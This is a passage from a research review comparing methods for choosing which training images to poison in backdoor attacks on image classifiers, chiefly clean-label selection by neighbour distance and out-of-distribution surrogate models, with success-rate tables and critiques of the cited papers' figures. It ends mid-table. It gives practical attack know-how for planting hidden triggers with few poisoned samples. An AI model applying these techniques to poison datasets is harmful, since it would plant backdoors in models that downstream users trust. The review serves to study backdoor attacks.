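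Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks*, compared selection by loss, gradient norm and forgetting events on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the images poisoned. With the BadNets trigger, the ASR was 37% for random selection, 53% for both loss and gradient norm, and 72% for forgetting events. With Blended, it was 53% for random selection, 59% for loss, 58% for gradient norm and 71% for forgetting events. One possible reason for the gap is the timing problem that Wu, Han and colleagues met with RD. Loss and gradient norm are measured at one point in training, and late in training the model has already fitted many of the hard images. Forgetting events are counted over the whole run, so the count still reflects how hard those images were to learn.

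Wu, Sun and colleagues also recorded which class the model switched to when it made a mistake, and gave less weight to the most common confusions. If aeroplanes are usually confused with birds, an aeroplane that the model briefly classifies as a horse would count for more than one it classifies as a bird. At best, this weighting raised the ASR from 72% to 82% with BadNets and from 71% to 85% with Blended, but one of the four formulas tested lowered the BadNets figure to 69%. An attacker who cannot test on the victim's model would have to guess which formula to use, although Wu, Sun and colleagues suggest that the area covered by the trigger is some guide.

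The forgetting scores of Xia and colleagues and of Gao and colleagues measure different things. Xia and colleagues' score, for a dirty-label attack, counts how often the model stops classifying a truck with a trigger as an "aeroplane", while Gao and colleagues' score, for a clean-label attack, counts how often it stops classifying an ordinary aeroplane correctly. A good result for one score is therefore weak evidence for the other.

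### Confidence, balance or coverage?

Later methods use different criteria for choosing which images to poison. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack via Confidence-Driven Sampling* (He et al., 2024) chooses images for which a model has low confidence. If confidence means the probability of the image's own label, this gives the same ranking as the loss. When Li, Xia and colleagues tried a confidence score inside FUS in their dirty-label tests, the ASR was 91.0%, slightly below the 92.3% they got with forgetting events.

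Wei, He and colleagues (2025), in *Influence-Based Fair Selection for Sample-Discriminative Backdoor Attacks*, start from a failure of the earlier methods. On ImageNet-10, with 1% of the training set poisoned, the ASR of both FUS and RD dropped by more than 40% when they halved the strength of the trigger. With a weak trigger, FUS chose very unequal numbers of images from the different classes, and the finished backdoor worked on images of some classes and poorly on others. Their remedy is to choose the same number from each class and to rank the images within a class by influence:

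φ(*i*) = −*g′*ᵀ*H*⁻¹*g*ᵢ.

Here *g*ᵢ is the loss gradient of training image *i*, *g′* is the average loss gradient over a set of triggered validation images, and *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. The formula estimates how the loss on triggered images would change if image *i* had slightly more weight in training. This is closer to the attacker's goal than a difficulty score, but it takes a lot of computation. To save time, Wei and colleagues compute it only for typical images, those closest to the average of their class, because these had the most influence in a small test with artificial data. The method is for dirty-label attacks.

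Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Matters*, object to ranking images one at a time. The images at the top of a list may all resemble each other, and a second near-copy teaches the model little that the first did not. This costs most when the attacker can poison only a few. In their method, distributional feature coverage sample selection (DFCS), a public pretrained network turns each image outside the target class into a feature vector. A standard clustering algorithm, k-means, then sorts the vectors into *B* groups, where *B* is the number of images to poison, and the attacker takes the image nearest the centre of each group. The aim is a low coverage error,

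Δ = the average, over all candidates, of the squared distance to the nearest chosen image.

In dirty-label tests with BadNets and Blended on three datasets, DFCS reached a mean ASR of 96.30%. It had the highest ASR of seven methods in all six combinations of attack and dataset, beating the best competitor by an average of 4.6 percentage points. With 20 poisoned CIFAR-10 images and BadNets, the ASR was 81% for random selection, 86% for FUS, 91% for RD and 98% for DFCS. DFCS took 21 seconds to select images on CIFAR-10, while FUS took about an hour.

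Yang and colleagues prove that poisoning a set with good coverage and groups of similar size has nearly the same immediate effect on a model, per image, as poisoning all the candidates. This is a reason to expect DFCS to beat an unlucky random draw, but it doesn't show that coverage should beat a good ranking, since a ranking tries to find images that are better than the average candidate. The evidence for DFCS's advantage over FUS and RD is therefore experimental, and it comes from one research group poisoning 20 to 150 images. Coverage may matter less for an attacker who poisons 500 images and so has more room for near-copies.

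Still, other work supports the point about variety. Li, Xia and colleagues found that their attack succeeded less often when they chose images strictly by γ ranking, and that drawing at random from a larger group restored its success. Wu, Sun and colleagues improved their attack, which used clean labels, by favouring less common mistakes.

The preference for typical images is harder to carry over to clean-label attacks. Yang and colleagues also tried an alternative to k-means that minimises the largest distance between any candidate and its nearest chosen image, which tends to select outliers. Its ASR was only about 51%, far below that of random selection. In clean-label attacks, however, unusual images work better than average ones. The two-feature model suggests a way to reconcile these results, because in that model an image is more useful the less its content supports its label. Support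 is weakest when a correctly labelled aeroplane looks unusual, or when a truck labelled "aeroplane" is unmistakably a truck. This does not explain why FUS favoured automobiles for the target "truck", but it is a good reason to distrust dirty-label results as a guide to clean-label selection. Yang and colleagues treat the clean-label case as a separate problem and leave it for future work.

### What the methods require

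| Method | What the attacker needs | Labels in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| FUS | Images of all classes; ten or more full training runs | Dirty |
| FUS++ | Images of all classes; two rounds of training | Dirty, with one clean-label experiment |
| RD score | Images of all classes; ten short training runs | Dirty |
| Loss, gradient norm or forgetting events | Target-class images to poison; a model trained on all classes | Clean |
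| Forgetting events weighted by type of mistake | The same, plus a record of which wrong class the model chose | Clean |
| Confidence-driven sampling | A model trained for the task | Yang and colleagues do not list it as a clean-label method |
| Influence-based selection | Images of all classes; a trained model; validation images | Dirty |
| DFCS | Images of the other classes; a public pretrained network | Dirty |

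A single-class supplier has almost none of this. Suppose the supplier trains a classifier on aeroplanes alone. A classifier computes each class's probability by dividing the exponential of its raw output by the sum of the exponentials for all classes. With one class, this gives *p* = e^*z*/e^*z* = 1 for every image. The loss, −ln *p*, and its gradient are both 0, and there are no forgetting events because the model cannot misclassify an image. Adding nine unused outputs changes little, since the model soon learns to classify every image as an aeroplane.

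A pretrained public classifier does not solve the problem either. Loss, confidence and forgetting events all depend on the probability of the target class, and no public classifier has an output for a particular employee's face. Even where a suitable output exists, the score depends on which classes the classifier learned to tell apart. For example, an aeroplane photographed from below may be hard to classify because it looks like a bird, but easy if the victim's dataset contains no birds.

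DFCS is a partial exception because it needs no classifier. As published, it chooses images from the other classes and changes their labels, which the single-class supplier cannot do. The supplier could run the same clustering on target-class images, but the method would pick the most typical image from each group, and typical images are poor candidates when the labels stay correct.

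## How can hard images be found without seeing the other classes?

A supplier of one class has neither the victim's network nor the images of the other classes. The missing network is the smaller problem. *Deep Learning on a Data Diet* reports that EL2N scores from one network and one set of training settings can guide which images to drop when training a different network. On CIFAR-10, ResNet18 and the much deeper ResNet50 tolerated the removal of the same amount of data, which suggests that the ranking depends mostly on the dataset rather than the network. But that dataset contained every class. A supplier of aeroplane images can use another network, but still has to guess which aeroplanes will be hard to distinguish from the classes whose images it lacks.

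Nguyen and colleagues guess which images are hard either by comparing the images in the class with each other and picking the odd ones out, or by training a classifier on the class and unrelated images that stand in for the missing classes.

The work began as a paper at a NeurIPS 2023 workshop on backdoors, *Clean-label Backdoor Attacks by Selectively Poisoning with Limited Information from Target Class*. Its abstract describes only the comparison within the class, using networks pretrained without labels, and reports an ASR of 91% for the SIG trigger at a "10% poisoning ratio". In the full paper, choosing images with the same kind of network gives SIG an ASR of 80.59% on ResNet18 with 10% of the CIFAR-10 aeroplanes poisoned. The two figures need not conflict, since the abstract names neither the dataset nor the victim model, but the later one is safer to use because its experiment is described.

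### Comparing images within the class

The attacker starts with a public feature extractor *g*, a pretrained network that turns an image into a vector describing its content. The method has four steps:

1. Compute the vector *z*ᵢ = *g*(*x*ᵢ) for every image *x*ᵢ in the target class.
2. For each pair of images, compute the cosine distance *d*(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ) = 1 − *z*ᵢ·*z*ⱼ / (‖*z*ᵢ‖‖*z*ⱼ‖).
3. Give each image the score *s*(*x*) = (1/*k*) × the sum of its distances to its *k* nearest neighbours in the class.
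4. Poison the *m* images with the highest scores.

The cosine distance between two vectors is 0 if they point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles, regardless of their lengths. A high score means that even the most similar images in the class are not very similar to the one being scored. Nguyen and colleagues set *k* to 50 in their main experiments.

The extractors are two versions of ResNet50. One is supervised and learned from the labels of ImageNet, a large public photo collection. The other learned by VICReg, a self-supervised method, which needs no labels. Such methods typically train a network to give similar vectors to two altered copies of the same picture. A network could do this by giving every picture the same vector, so VICReg adds a term that keeps the vectors varied.

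The idea comes from research on reducing the size of training sets. Ben Sorscher and colleagues (2022) used self-supervised networks to identify the hard images in ImageNet. By keeping those, they could discard 20–30% of the collection with almost no loss of performance. Nguyen and colleagues plotted the VICReg vectors of CIFAR-10 and GTSRB in two dimensions and found that images with the same label formed clusters. They infer that an image far from its cluster has different features and is therefore harder to learn. The clusters show that the extractor responds to the content that separates the classes, but the plot doesn't show whether the images at the edge of a cluster are hard for a victim's model.

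### A worked example

Suppose an extractor turns each image into a two-dimensional vector of length 1, so that a single angle describes the image. The target class has five images, at 0, 5, 10, 15 and 60 degrees. The distance between two images is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0.0038 for 5 degrees, 0.2929 for 45 degrees and 0.3572 for 50 degrees.

With *k* = 2, the image at 5 degrees has its nearest neighbours at 0 and 10 degrees, both 5 degrees away, so it scores 0.0038. The image at 60 degrees has its nearest neighbours at 15 and 10 degrees, so it scores (0.2929 + 0.3572)/2 = 0.325, about 85 times as high. An attacker who can poison only one image would choose the one at 60 degrees.

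A sixth image at 61 degrees would be as odd as the one at 60 degrees, but the two would be only one degree apart, a distance of 0.00015.

| Image | Five images, *k* = 2 | Six images, *k* = 1 | Six images, *k* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.0095 | 0.0038 | 0.0095 |
| 5° | 0.0038 | 0.0038 | 0.0038 |
| 10° | 0.0038 | 0.0038 | 0.0038 |
| 15° | 0.0095 | 0.0038 | 0.0095 |
| 60° | 0.325 | 0.00015 | 0.147 |
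| 61° | – | 0.00015 | 0.153 |

With *k* = 1, each of the two odd images has the other as its only neighbour, and both drop from the top of the ranking to the bottom. With *k* = 2, the second neighbour of each comes from the main group, and both return to the top. In general, a group of near-identical images drops from the top of the ranking if it has more than *k* members. At *k* = 50, that takes at least 51 images, about 1% of the CIFAR-10 aeroplanes. Their low score is partly justified, because a model that trains on 51 similar pictures can learn them as a separate type.

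The last column also illustrates Yang and colleagues' objection to scoring images one by one. An attacker who can poison two images would choose two that are practically identical.

Odd images stand out much less sharply in real data than in the example. In Nguyen and colleagues' plot for the CIFAR-10 aeroplanes, the scores run from roughly 0.15 to 0.5, which correspond to angles of about 32 and 60 degrees, so even an ordinary aeroplane is some way from its neighbours.

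The score only ranks images, so its usefulness depends on how far down the list the attacker has to go. To poison 250 aeroplanes, an attacker who has the full class takes the top twentieth of 5,000 images. The attacker mentioned earlier, who could see only a fifth of the class, had to take the top quarter of 1,000, which may be why partial access made the attack somewhat weaker.

### How well does distance stand in for difficulty?

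Nguyen and colleagues computed their score and EL2N for the aeroplane images in CIFAR-10 and found a Pearson correlation of 0.504. Squaring this gives about 0.25, so a linear relation with EL2N accounts for about a quarter of the variation in their score.

It isn't higher partly because the score is computed without the other classes, and an image's difficulty depends partly on them. An aeroplane in front of a bright orange sunset may be far from every other aeroplane and still be easy to learn, because no bird or ship in the dataset looks like it. Conversely, a seaplane may have many close neighbours among other seaplanes, while the model confuses all of them with ships.

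The extractor is another source of error. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, a paper on removing poisoned images from training sets, point out that ordinary classification training makes the classes easy to separate with a simple boundary but does not specifically place similar images close together. They therefore trained their own extractor instead of using a public one. Still, the problem can't be very serious for the attacker, since an ordinary supervised ResNet50 was one of the best extractors in the CIFAR-10 tests.

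An attacker also needs only the top of the ranking to be right. If the two scores followed a joint normal distribution with this correlation, about a third of the 500 images with the highest neighbour scores would also be among the 500 with the highest EL2N scores, compared with a tenth of 500 images chosen at random. The real distributions are probably not normal, so this estimate is rough, but it suggests that the method misses most of the hardest images.

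Selecting images using only the supplier's class still gives an attack about as strong as selecting them using the whole training set. For one test, Nguyen and colleagues trained a clean model on all of CIFAR-10 and used its loss to select aeroplanes, as Gao and colleagues had done. With BadNets, the attack success rate was 87.62% when images were selected by loss and 91.68% when they were selected by the neighbour score. With SIG, the rates were 80.76% by loss and 80.59% by the neighbour score.

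For Blended, they report an ASR of 58.20% with the loss and 66.45% with the neighbour score. The second number looks like a mistake. In their main results, 66.45% is the ASR with 20% of the class poisoned, but the other figures in this comparison for their own methods and for random selection are from the 10% setting. The neighbour score's ASR at 10% is 52.90%, about five points below the loss. With that figure, the two criteria perform roughly equally, and the claim that full access brings no advantage holds for two of the three triggers.

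If the neighbour score finds only some of the hardest images and works about as well as the loss, difficulty may not be the only thing that matters. Images far from the rest of the class are likely to have varied content, which should also help the attack if the entanglement account of Li and colleagues is right. Nobody has separated the two effects. Another possible explanation is that the loss of a fully trained model is a poor measure of difficulty.

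### Which extractor?

An attacker who doesn't know the victim's model can't test which public network gives the best ranking, so it matters how much the choice affects the result. Nguyen and colleagues tried seven networks on CIFAR-10. The table gives the ASR in per cent with 10% of the aeroplane images poisoned and ResNet18 as the victim.

| Source of the ranking | How the network learned | BadNets | Blended | SIG |
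|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | – | 45.0 | 37.6 | 60.5 |
| CLIP, neighbour score | Pictures with text | 76.0 | 43.2 | 65.5 |
| CLIP, match with the label text | Pictures with text | 87.8 | 50.9 | 71.8 |
| SimCLRv2 | Self-supervised | 84.6 | 54.3 | 73.6 |
| DINO | Self-supervised | 94.3 | 54.7 | 78.5 |
| VICReg | Self-supervised | 91.7 | 52.9 | 80.6 |
| ConvNext | Supervised | 86.1 | 54.3 | 72.7 |
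| ViT | Supervised | 84.0 | 56.0 | 79.7 |
| ResNet50 | Supervised | 92.1 | 60.9 | 85.4 |

Every network did better than random selection with every trigger. Among the six that learned from pictures alone, the worst choice still gained 39 percentage points with BadNets, 15 with Blended and 12 with SIG. An attacker who picked one of these six without knowing which was best would still get most of the best one's benefit.

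CLIP did worse. Nguyen and colleagues fed its image vectors into the neighbour score and, separately, scored each image by how poorly it matched the text of its label. They argue that CLIP did worse because it learns to bring pictures close to their descriptions and so ignores fine visual detail. This is plausible, since "a photo of an aeroplane" describes an ordinary aeroplane and an odd one equally well.

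This is only their hypothesis, and it does not fit all of their figures. The problem should affect the text-based score most, yet that score beat the neighbour score with all three triggers. With BadNets, it also beat three of the six networks trained on pictures alone. The reason may be that a poor match with the word "aeroplane" has more to do with what makes an image hard to classify than a large distance from other aeroplanes does.

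Matching with text has a different drawback for a single-class supplier. Unlike the neighbour score, which needs no label, it works only if CLIP has learned what the label means. Nguyen and colleagues note that CLIP has difficulty distinguishing different people's faces or dog breeds, and datasets of these are the kind in which each class might come from its own supplier.

Whether a supervised or a self-supervised network works better seems to depend on the victim's data. Nguyen and colleagues compared supervised and self-supervised versions of ResNet50 in 18 combinations of trigger, victim model and poisoning rate on each of their main datasets. The supervised version had the higher ASR in 13 of the 18 on CIFAR-10, which contains everyday objects like those in ImageNet, while the self-supervised version had the higher ASR in 13 of the 18 on traffic signs. They conclude that self-supervised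 features work better when the victim's images are unlike those the extractor learned from. A supervised network can discard features that don't help it tell ImageNet's classes apart, and some of those features may distinguish one traffic sign from another. However, many of the margins are small, and the self-supervised version's advantage on traffic signs comes mainly from BadNets and SIG.

### How many neighbours?

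Nguyen and colleagues also varied *k*, using the SIG trigger and again poisoning 10% of the aeroplanes. The ASR was 82.35% at *k* = 5, 80.59% at *k* = 50, 78.92% at *k* = 500, 79.41% at *k* = 1,000, 77.34% at *k* = 5,000 and 74.76% at *k* = 10,000. Random selection gave 60.54%. They recommend a small *k* and suggest that it reflects the local structure of the class, which widens the gap between the scores of outliers and easy images.

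It helps to look at what happens when *k* covers the whole class. Let *u*ᵢ be the vector of image *i* scaled to length 1, and let *μ* be the average of all these vectors. The average distance from an image with scaled vector *u* to the *n* images in the class is

(1/*n*) × the sum of (1 − *u*·*u*ᵢ) = 1 − *u*·*μ*.

If *k* includes every other image in the class, the score depends only on how far the image points away from the class average. That is a bad guide if the class has several distinct types. Suppose three images are at 0, 1 and 2 degrees, three more are at 88, 89 and 90 degrees, and one odd image is at 45. With *k* = 2, the odd image scores 0.27 and all the others less than 0.001. With *k* = 6, it scores 0.28 and the others between 0.52 and 0.54. The odd image now ranks last because it lies between the two groups, closest to the average.

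The ablation includes a setting of 10,000 neighbours, which is impossible under the definition of the score. The target class has 5,000 images, so an image has at most 4,999 neighbours, or 5,000 if it counts as its own neighbour. The paper describes this setting as choosing the images far from the mean, but doesn't explain where the other neighbours would come from.

The code may have used all the available images. In that case, *k* = 5,000 and *k* = 10,000 produce the same ranking, and the gap of 2.6 percentage points between them is due to chance in training. That gap is larger than the one between *k* = 5 and *k* = 50 and almost as large as the one between *k* = 5 and *k* = 1,000, and Nguyen and colleagues give a single figure for each setting with no measure of spread. Alternatively, the neighbours may have included images from other classes, which the attacker is not supposed to have.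 Either way, the evidence for a small *k* is weak, but the evidence for using the score at all is much stronger, because even the worst setting beat random selection by 14 points.

### Putting unrelated pictures in place of the missing classes

A classifier trained only on the target class cannot rank its images by difficulty, so Nguyen and colleagues have the attacker train a surrogate model on those images merged with unrelated, out-of-distribution (OOD) images. The attacker then ranks the target-class images by their loss under this model and adds the trigger to those with the highest loss.

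In the traffic-sign example, the attacker supplies pictures of the 120 km/h speed limit sign, and the surrogate learns to tell the sign from churches and garbage trucks. If the surrogate gives one picture a probability of 0.97 of being the sign, the loss is −ln 0.97 = 0.03. If it gives a dark, blurred picture a probability of 0.60, the loss is 0.51, and that picture ranks higher. The intuition, according to Nguyen and colleagues' conference slides, is that it is enough to tell the target class from any other class.

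Han and colleagues describe an earlier attack, Narcissus, that also trains a surrogate model on a public OOD dataset with the target class added. Narcissus uses the model to compute its trigger, whereas Nguyen and colleagues use theirs to choose the images.

The intuition holds for images that are hard for general reasons. A picture that is blurred, badly cropped or taken from a strange angle will look less like an aeroplane whatever the other classes are. But some images are hard because they resemble one particular class, and there is no reason for a surrogate whose only other classes are churches and garbage trucks to give a high loss to an aeroplane that looks like a bird.

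The surrogate's task can also be too easy. If the supplied images and the OOD images differ superficially, for example in sharpness or typical colours, the model may separate them on that basis and learn little about what the target class looks like. Nguyen and colleagues also measure the loss after training, which risks the timing problem that Wu, Han and colleagues had with their representation distance.

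### One class of unrelated pictures or many?

The attacker can keep or discard the labels of the OOD images. In the multiple-class variant, a surrogate for an OOD dataset with *n* classes has *n* + 1 outputs, one for each OOD class and one for the target class. In the single-class variant, all OOD images share the label "other", and the surrogate is a binary classifier that separates them from the target class.

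Merging the OOD classes creates an imbalance. Nguyen and colleagues take their OOD images from TinyImageNet, which has 100,000 training images in 200 classes. With all of these and only 5,000 aeroplanes, a surrogate that always predicted "other" would be right 95% of the time. With 1,500 traffic signs, it would be right 98.5% of the time. The surrogate could therefore score well without learning the target class. To avoid this, they keep only as many OOD images as there are target-class images, spread evenly over the OOD classes. For 5,000 aeroplanes, this means 25 images from each of the 200 classes.

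The single-class variant generally works better. Across the two main datasets, with three triggers, two victim models and three poisoning rates, it had the higher ASR in 28 of 36 comparisons. Most of that advantage came from traffic signs, where it had the higher ASR in 17 of 18 comparisons. On CIFAR-10 the figure was 11 of 18, close to an even split. In the 2024 preprint of *Wicked Oddities*, though not in the conference version, Nguyen and colleagues explain the advantage by arguing that a surrogate with many outputs must also learn to tell the OOD classes apart, which leaves less of its training for the target class.

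Their comparison of 10 OOD classes with 200, using the SIG trigger, supports this. The table shows the ASR in per cent when 10% of the target class is poisoned.

| Dataset and victim model | Multiple-class, 10 | Multiple-class, 200 | Single-class, 10 | Single-class, 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 80.8 | 71.3 | 79.1 | 81.1 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG19 | 65.8 | 54.6 | 72.4 | 68.5 |
| GTSRB, ResNet18 | 47.6 | 48.4 | 51.7 | 50.0 |
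| GTSRB, VGG19 | 29.0 | 27.1 | 38.5 | 42.3 |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that adding OOD classes does not make the attack more effective. With the multiple-class variant on CIFAR-10, going from 10 classes to 200 lowered the attack's success rate by 9 to 12 percentage points in five of the six combinations of victim model and poisoning rate. With the single-class variant, the changes were mostly small and went in both directions. This difference is what we would expect from the preprint's explanation, because the single-class surrogate never has to tell the OOD classes apart, however many there are.

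However, if the multiple-class surrogate trains on all 500 images of each OOD class, adding classes also reduces the aeroplanes' share of its training set, from half with 10 OOD classes to less than 5% with 200. This dilution alone could explain the drop. Either way, a small collection of unrelated pictures is at least as good for the attacker as a large one.

The paper is also inconsistent about which surrogate produced the main results. The multiple-class surrogate is described as having 201 classes, all of TinyImageNet plus the target. But the SIG figures in the main results are identical to the 10-class figures in this test, for both datasets, both victim models and all three poisoning rates. The same is true of the single-class variant. The published SIG results therefore almost certainly come from surrogates that saw 10 OOD classes, and the same is likely for BadNets and Blended, although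 the paper has no separate test for them. Someone who trained on 201 classes, as described, could expect a noticeably weaker attack on CIFAR-10 than the main results show.

### Choosing between the two methods

Comparing images within the class takes much less computation than the OOD method, which requires a full training run for each new target class. The attacker runs each image through a public network once, and the same network works for every class. A class of 5,000 images then requires about 12.5 million comparisons between pairs of vectors, which is a small job for an ordinary computer.

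Nguyen and colleagues list the neighbour method as requiring no training and no extra data. The attacker needs neither, but the method relies on an extractor that somebody else trained on a very large number of pictures, and those pictures must have something in common with the target class. Such extractors are easy to find for photographs of objects. A supplier of an unusual kind of image, such as readings from a specialised sensor, might not find a suitable one, but could still train a surrogate on whatever other images were available.

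The neighbour score needs fewer resources than the single-class OOD method and is usually stronger. With VICReg as the extractor, it had a higher ASR in 14 of 18 comparisons on CIFAR-10 and in 14 of 18 on GTSRB. Nguyen and colleagues call its advantage on CIFAR-10 consistent, which is a little too strong. For instance, with Blended on ResNet18 and 10% of the class poisoned, it reached 52.9%, while both OOD variants reached about 57%.

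The methods are likely to go wrong on different images. The neighbour score favours unusual images, including ones with a strange border or an odd colour cast that the victim's model would classify easily. It needs only the class itself and a public network, so a data buyer could also compute it and inspect the same images first. The OOD method is less likely to choose an image just because it is unusual, since the surrogate may still recognise it easily. It is weakest on datasets whose classes closely resemble each other.

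When a 120 km/h traffic sign is hard to classify, the reason is often that it looks like a 100 km/h sign, but a model can separate speed limit signs from churches without learning to tell the numbers apart. In tests with VGG19 on traffic signs, the multiple-class variant did worse than random selection at all three poisoning rates with both Blended and SIG. The attacker would have had no warning of this, because the surrogate's accuracy does not show how the victim's model will respond to the chosen images.

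## How much does selection raise the success rate, and where does it fail?

Nguyen and colleagues used one experimental design to compare their methods with random selection. They poisoned 5%, 10% or 20% of the target class with one of the three triggers, then trained a ResNet18 or the older VGG19 on the combined dataset for 300 epochs. These rates correspond to 250, 500 and 1,000 aeroplane images in CIFAR-10 and 75, 150 and 300 sign images in GTSRB.

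The table gives the ASR in per cent when 10% of the class is poisoned. The self-supervised and supervised columns both use the neighbour score, with features from VICReg and an ordinary ResNet50 respectively.

| Dataset and victim | Trigger | Random | Self-supervised | Supervised | Multiple-class OOD | Single-class OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | BadNets | 45.0 | 91.7 | 92.1 | 81.3 | 80.8 |
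| | Blended | 37.6 | 52.9 | 60.9 | 56.9 | 57.3 |
| | SIG | 60.5 | 80.6 | 85.4 | 80.8 | 79.1 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG19 | BadNets | 78.4 | 82.6 | 89.6 | 88.4 | 81.0 |
| | Blended | 23.8 | 42.2 | 38.8 | 38.4 | 40.6 |
| | SIG | 45.5 | 70.2 | 74.4 | 65.8 | 72.4 |
| GTSRB, ResNet18 | BadNets | 5.8 | 10.9 | 8.5 | 5.8 | 6.2 |
| | Blended | 41.5 | 48.0 | 47.9 | 43.2 | 50.1 |
| | SIG | 48.1 | 57.1 | 56.1 | 47.6 | 51.7 |
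| GTSRB, VGG19 | BadNets | 6.4 | 10.2 | 8.5 | 6.2 | 6.7 |
| | Blended | 26.4 | 29.8 | 32.8 | 20.2 | 33.2 |
| | SIG | 33.9 | 42.7 | 39.5 | 29.0 | 38.5 |

The OOD methods always used a ResNet18 as the surrogate model, so when the victim was also a ResNet18, the surrogate happened to share its architecture. The VGG19 rows are the fairer test of an attacker who doesn't know the victim's architecture.

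### Everyday objects

On CIFAR-10, all four methods beat random selection with every trigger, victim model and poisoning rate. For ResNet18 at the 10% rate, Nguyen and colleagues describe the gain in success rate as 20 to 40 percentage points, but their results range from 15 points (Blended with self-supervised features) to 47 (BadNets with supervised features).

Selection adds less when random selection already works well. On VGG19, poisoning 500 random images gives BadNets an ASR of 78%, and self-supervised selection adds only 4 points. On ResNet18, as the poisoning rate rises from 5% to 20%, the gain from self-supervised selection falls from 55 points to 21 with BadNets and from 26 to 8 with SIG. With Blended, whose ASR stays well below 100%, the gain rises from 16 points to 22.

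Because of this ceiling, a more informative measure is how many random images it takes to match a selected set. On ResNet18 it takes roughly four times as many. The success rates with 250 selected images and 1,000 random ones are 86% and 78% with BadNets, 45% and 44% with Blended, and 76% and 78% with SIG. On VGG19 the factor is also about four with BadNets, but only about two with SIG and somewhere in between with Blended. In dirty-label tests on CIFAR-10, FUS needed about half to three-quarters as many images as random selection. The experiments differ in too many ways for a strict comparison, but selection may well matter more when the labels stay correct.

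Clean accuracy hardly changed. With SIG on ResNet18 at the 10% rate, it was 94.60% for random selection and 94.80% for self-supervised selection, and all the ResNet18 figures for CIFAR-10 are between 94.3% and 94.9%. But these figures average over ten classes. The attacker puts the trigger on the most unusual aeroplanes, so the model sees fewer clean examples of them and might classify them less well. If accuracy on aeroplanes fell by 5 points, the overall figure would fall by only half a point, which is small enough to fit within that range. Nguyen and colleagues do not report accuracy for the target class alone.

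### Traffic signs

On GTSRB, self-supervised selection still beat random selection in all 18 combinations of trigger, victim and rate, but the average gain was only 6 points, compared with 21 on CIFAR-10.

Selection fails most clearly with BadNets. On ResNet18 at the 10% poisoning rate, it raised the ASR from 5.80% to 10.91%, and the 5.80% may not reflect a backdoor. A trigger with no effect would score about 4% if the count included test images of the target class and that class's share of the test set is similar to its share of the training set. Increasing the number of randomly chosen poisoned images from 75 to 300 raised the ASR only from 5.7% to 6.1%. With selection, the attack did begin to work at the highest poisoning rate, where supervised features brought the ASR to 21%.

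On traffic signs, SIG's ASR barely rose as more images were poisoned. With random selection on ResNet18, it was 47.6% with 75 poisoned images, 48.1% with 150 and 48.7% with 300. Either 75 images already teach the model nearly everything it will learn about the stripes, or the stripes push signs towards this class even without poisoning. Testing an unpoisoned model on striped images would show which, but Nguyen and colleagues report no such test. *Checkerboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a new clean-label trigger, does report one. Its unpoisoned models assigned at most 5.2% of triggered images to the target class, though with a different trigger and different datasets.

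The gain may be so much smaller on traffic signs because few of the images are hard to learn. ResNet18 classifies 99% of the test signs correctly, so perhaps a model can learn even the oddest signs in the class without relying much on the trigger. But VGG19 makes about four times as many mistakes on these signs, and its gains were no larger (5 points on average, against 7 for ResNet18). Traffic signs may also look too unlike the photographs used to train the feature extractors, which would fit the better results of self-supervised features here. Neither explanation accounts for the near-total failure of BadNets with random images.

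The multiple-class OOD method did worse than random selection in 10 of the 18 combinations, falling 5 to 6 points below it with Blended and SIG on VGG19 at the 10% rate. Nguyen and colleagues describe the improvements on this dataset as consistent, but that is true only of the other three methods.

### Faces, drawings and transformers

Further tests used other datasets and network types. The table gives the ASR in per cent for random selection, then for selection by the neighbour score. The score uses self-supervised features, except possibly on ImageNet-Sketch, for which Nguyen and colleagues do not specify the features.

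| Test | BadNets | Blended | SIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig faces, 20% of the class | – | – | 13.2 → 24.9 |
| PubFig faces, 50% of the class | – | – | 29.3 → 62.1 |
| TinyImageNet | – | – | 13.8 → 38.5 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.8 → 2.4 | 19.4 → 31.1 | 28.7 → 39.2 |
| CIFAR-10, ViT victim | 11.3 → 47.2 | 23.1 → 38.6 | 35.6 → 45.0 |
| GTSRB, DeiT victim | 6.7 → 7.5 | 26.9 → 54.7 | 31.9 → 38.3 |

In face recognition, the attacker has to poison a large part of the class. With 20% of one person's photographs poisoned, the model identified only about a quarter of triggered faces as that person. The ASR reached 62% only with half of the 322 photographs poisoned, or about 3% of the whole training set. At that same 50% rate, the other methods reached less, 40% with supervised features and 48% with the single-class OOD method. For this dataset, the OOD surrogate had the same architecture as the victim,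 which an attacker without knowledge of the victim model would not know to choose.

The gain on faces grows with the number of poisoned images, from 12 points to 33, whereas with BadNets on CIFAR-10 it shrinks. Both would happen if the ASR followed an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then levelling off, and selection made the steep part begin earlier. Selection adds little when the attacker poisons very few images, because the attack fails either way, or very many, because it succeeds either way. The flat SIG figures on traffic signs do not fit this explanation.

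TinyImageNet is close to the best case for the neighbour score, because it is a smaller variant of ImageNet, and the extractors' ImageNet training data probably included many of the images being scored. ImageNet-Sketch is a harder test because it contains drawings instead of photographs. Selection still raised the ASR there by 10 to 12 points with Blended and SIG, while BadNets barely worked with either kind of selection. The paper does not give the poisoning rate for either dataset, so the absolute values are hard to interpret.

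ViT and DeiT are transformers, networks that process an image as a sequence of patches. Nguyen and colleagues chose the images with a ResNet50, a very different kind of network, so the gains are good evidence that the choice carries over to an unknown victim. They summarise the gains as more than 30 points for BadNets and 10 for the other two triggers, Blended and SIG. This is accurate for BadNets and Blended on ViT, but the gains with SIG were 9 points on ViT and 6 on DeiT, and the gain with BadNets on DeiT was less than 1 point.

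The paper reports poisoning 500 images in these tests. For the traffic signs, that would be a third of the class, considerably more than in the main experiments, and BadNets still failed. The ViT had a clean accuracy of 98.8%, so it was almost certainly pretrained on a larger dataset. In *Checkerboard*, a small ViT trained on CIFAR-10 alone reached only 84%. This makes the ViT test one of the few in the paper that resemble current practice, since people usually adapt a pretrained network.

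### Small classes

Nguyen and colleagues also ranked the 43 classes of GTSRB by size and used SIG to attack the 1st, 14th, 28th and 43rd, poisoning 10% of each. The ASR is in per cent.

| Images in the class | Poisoned images | Random | Neighbour score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 150 | 48.1 | 57.1 |
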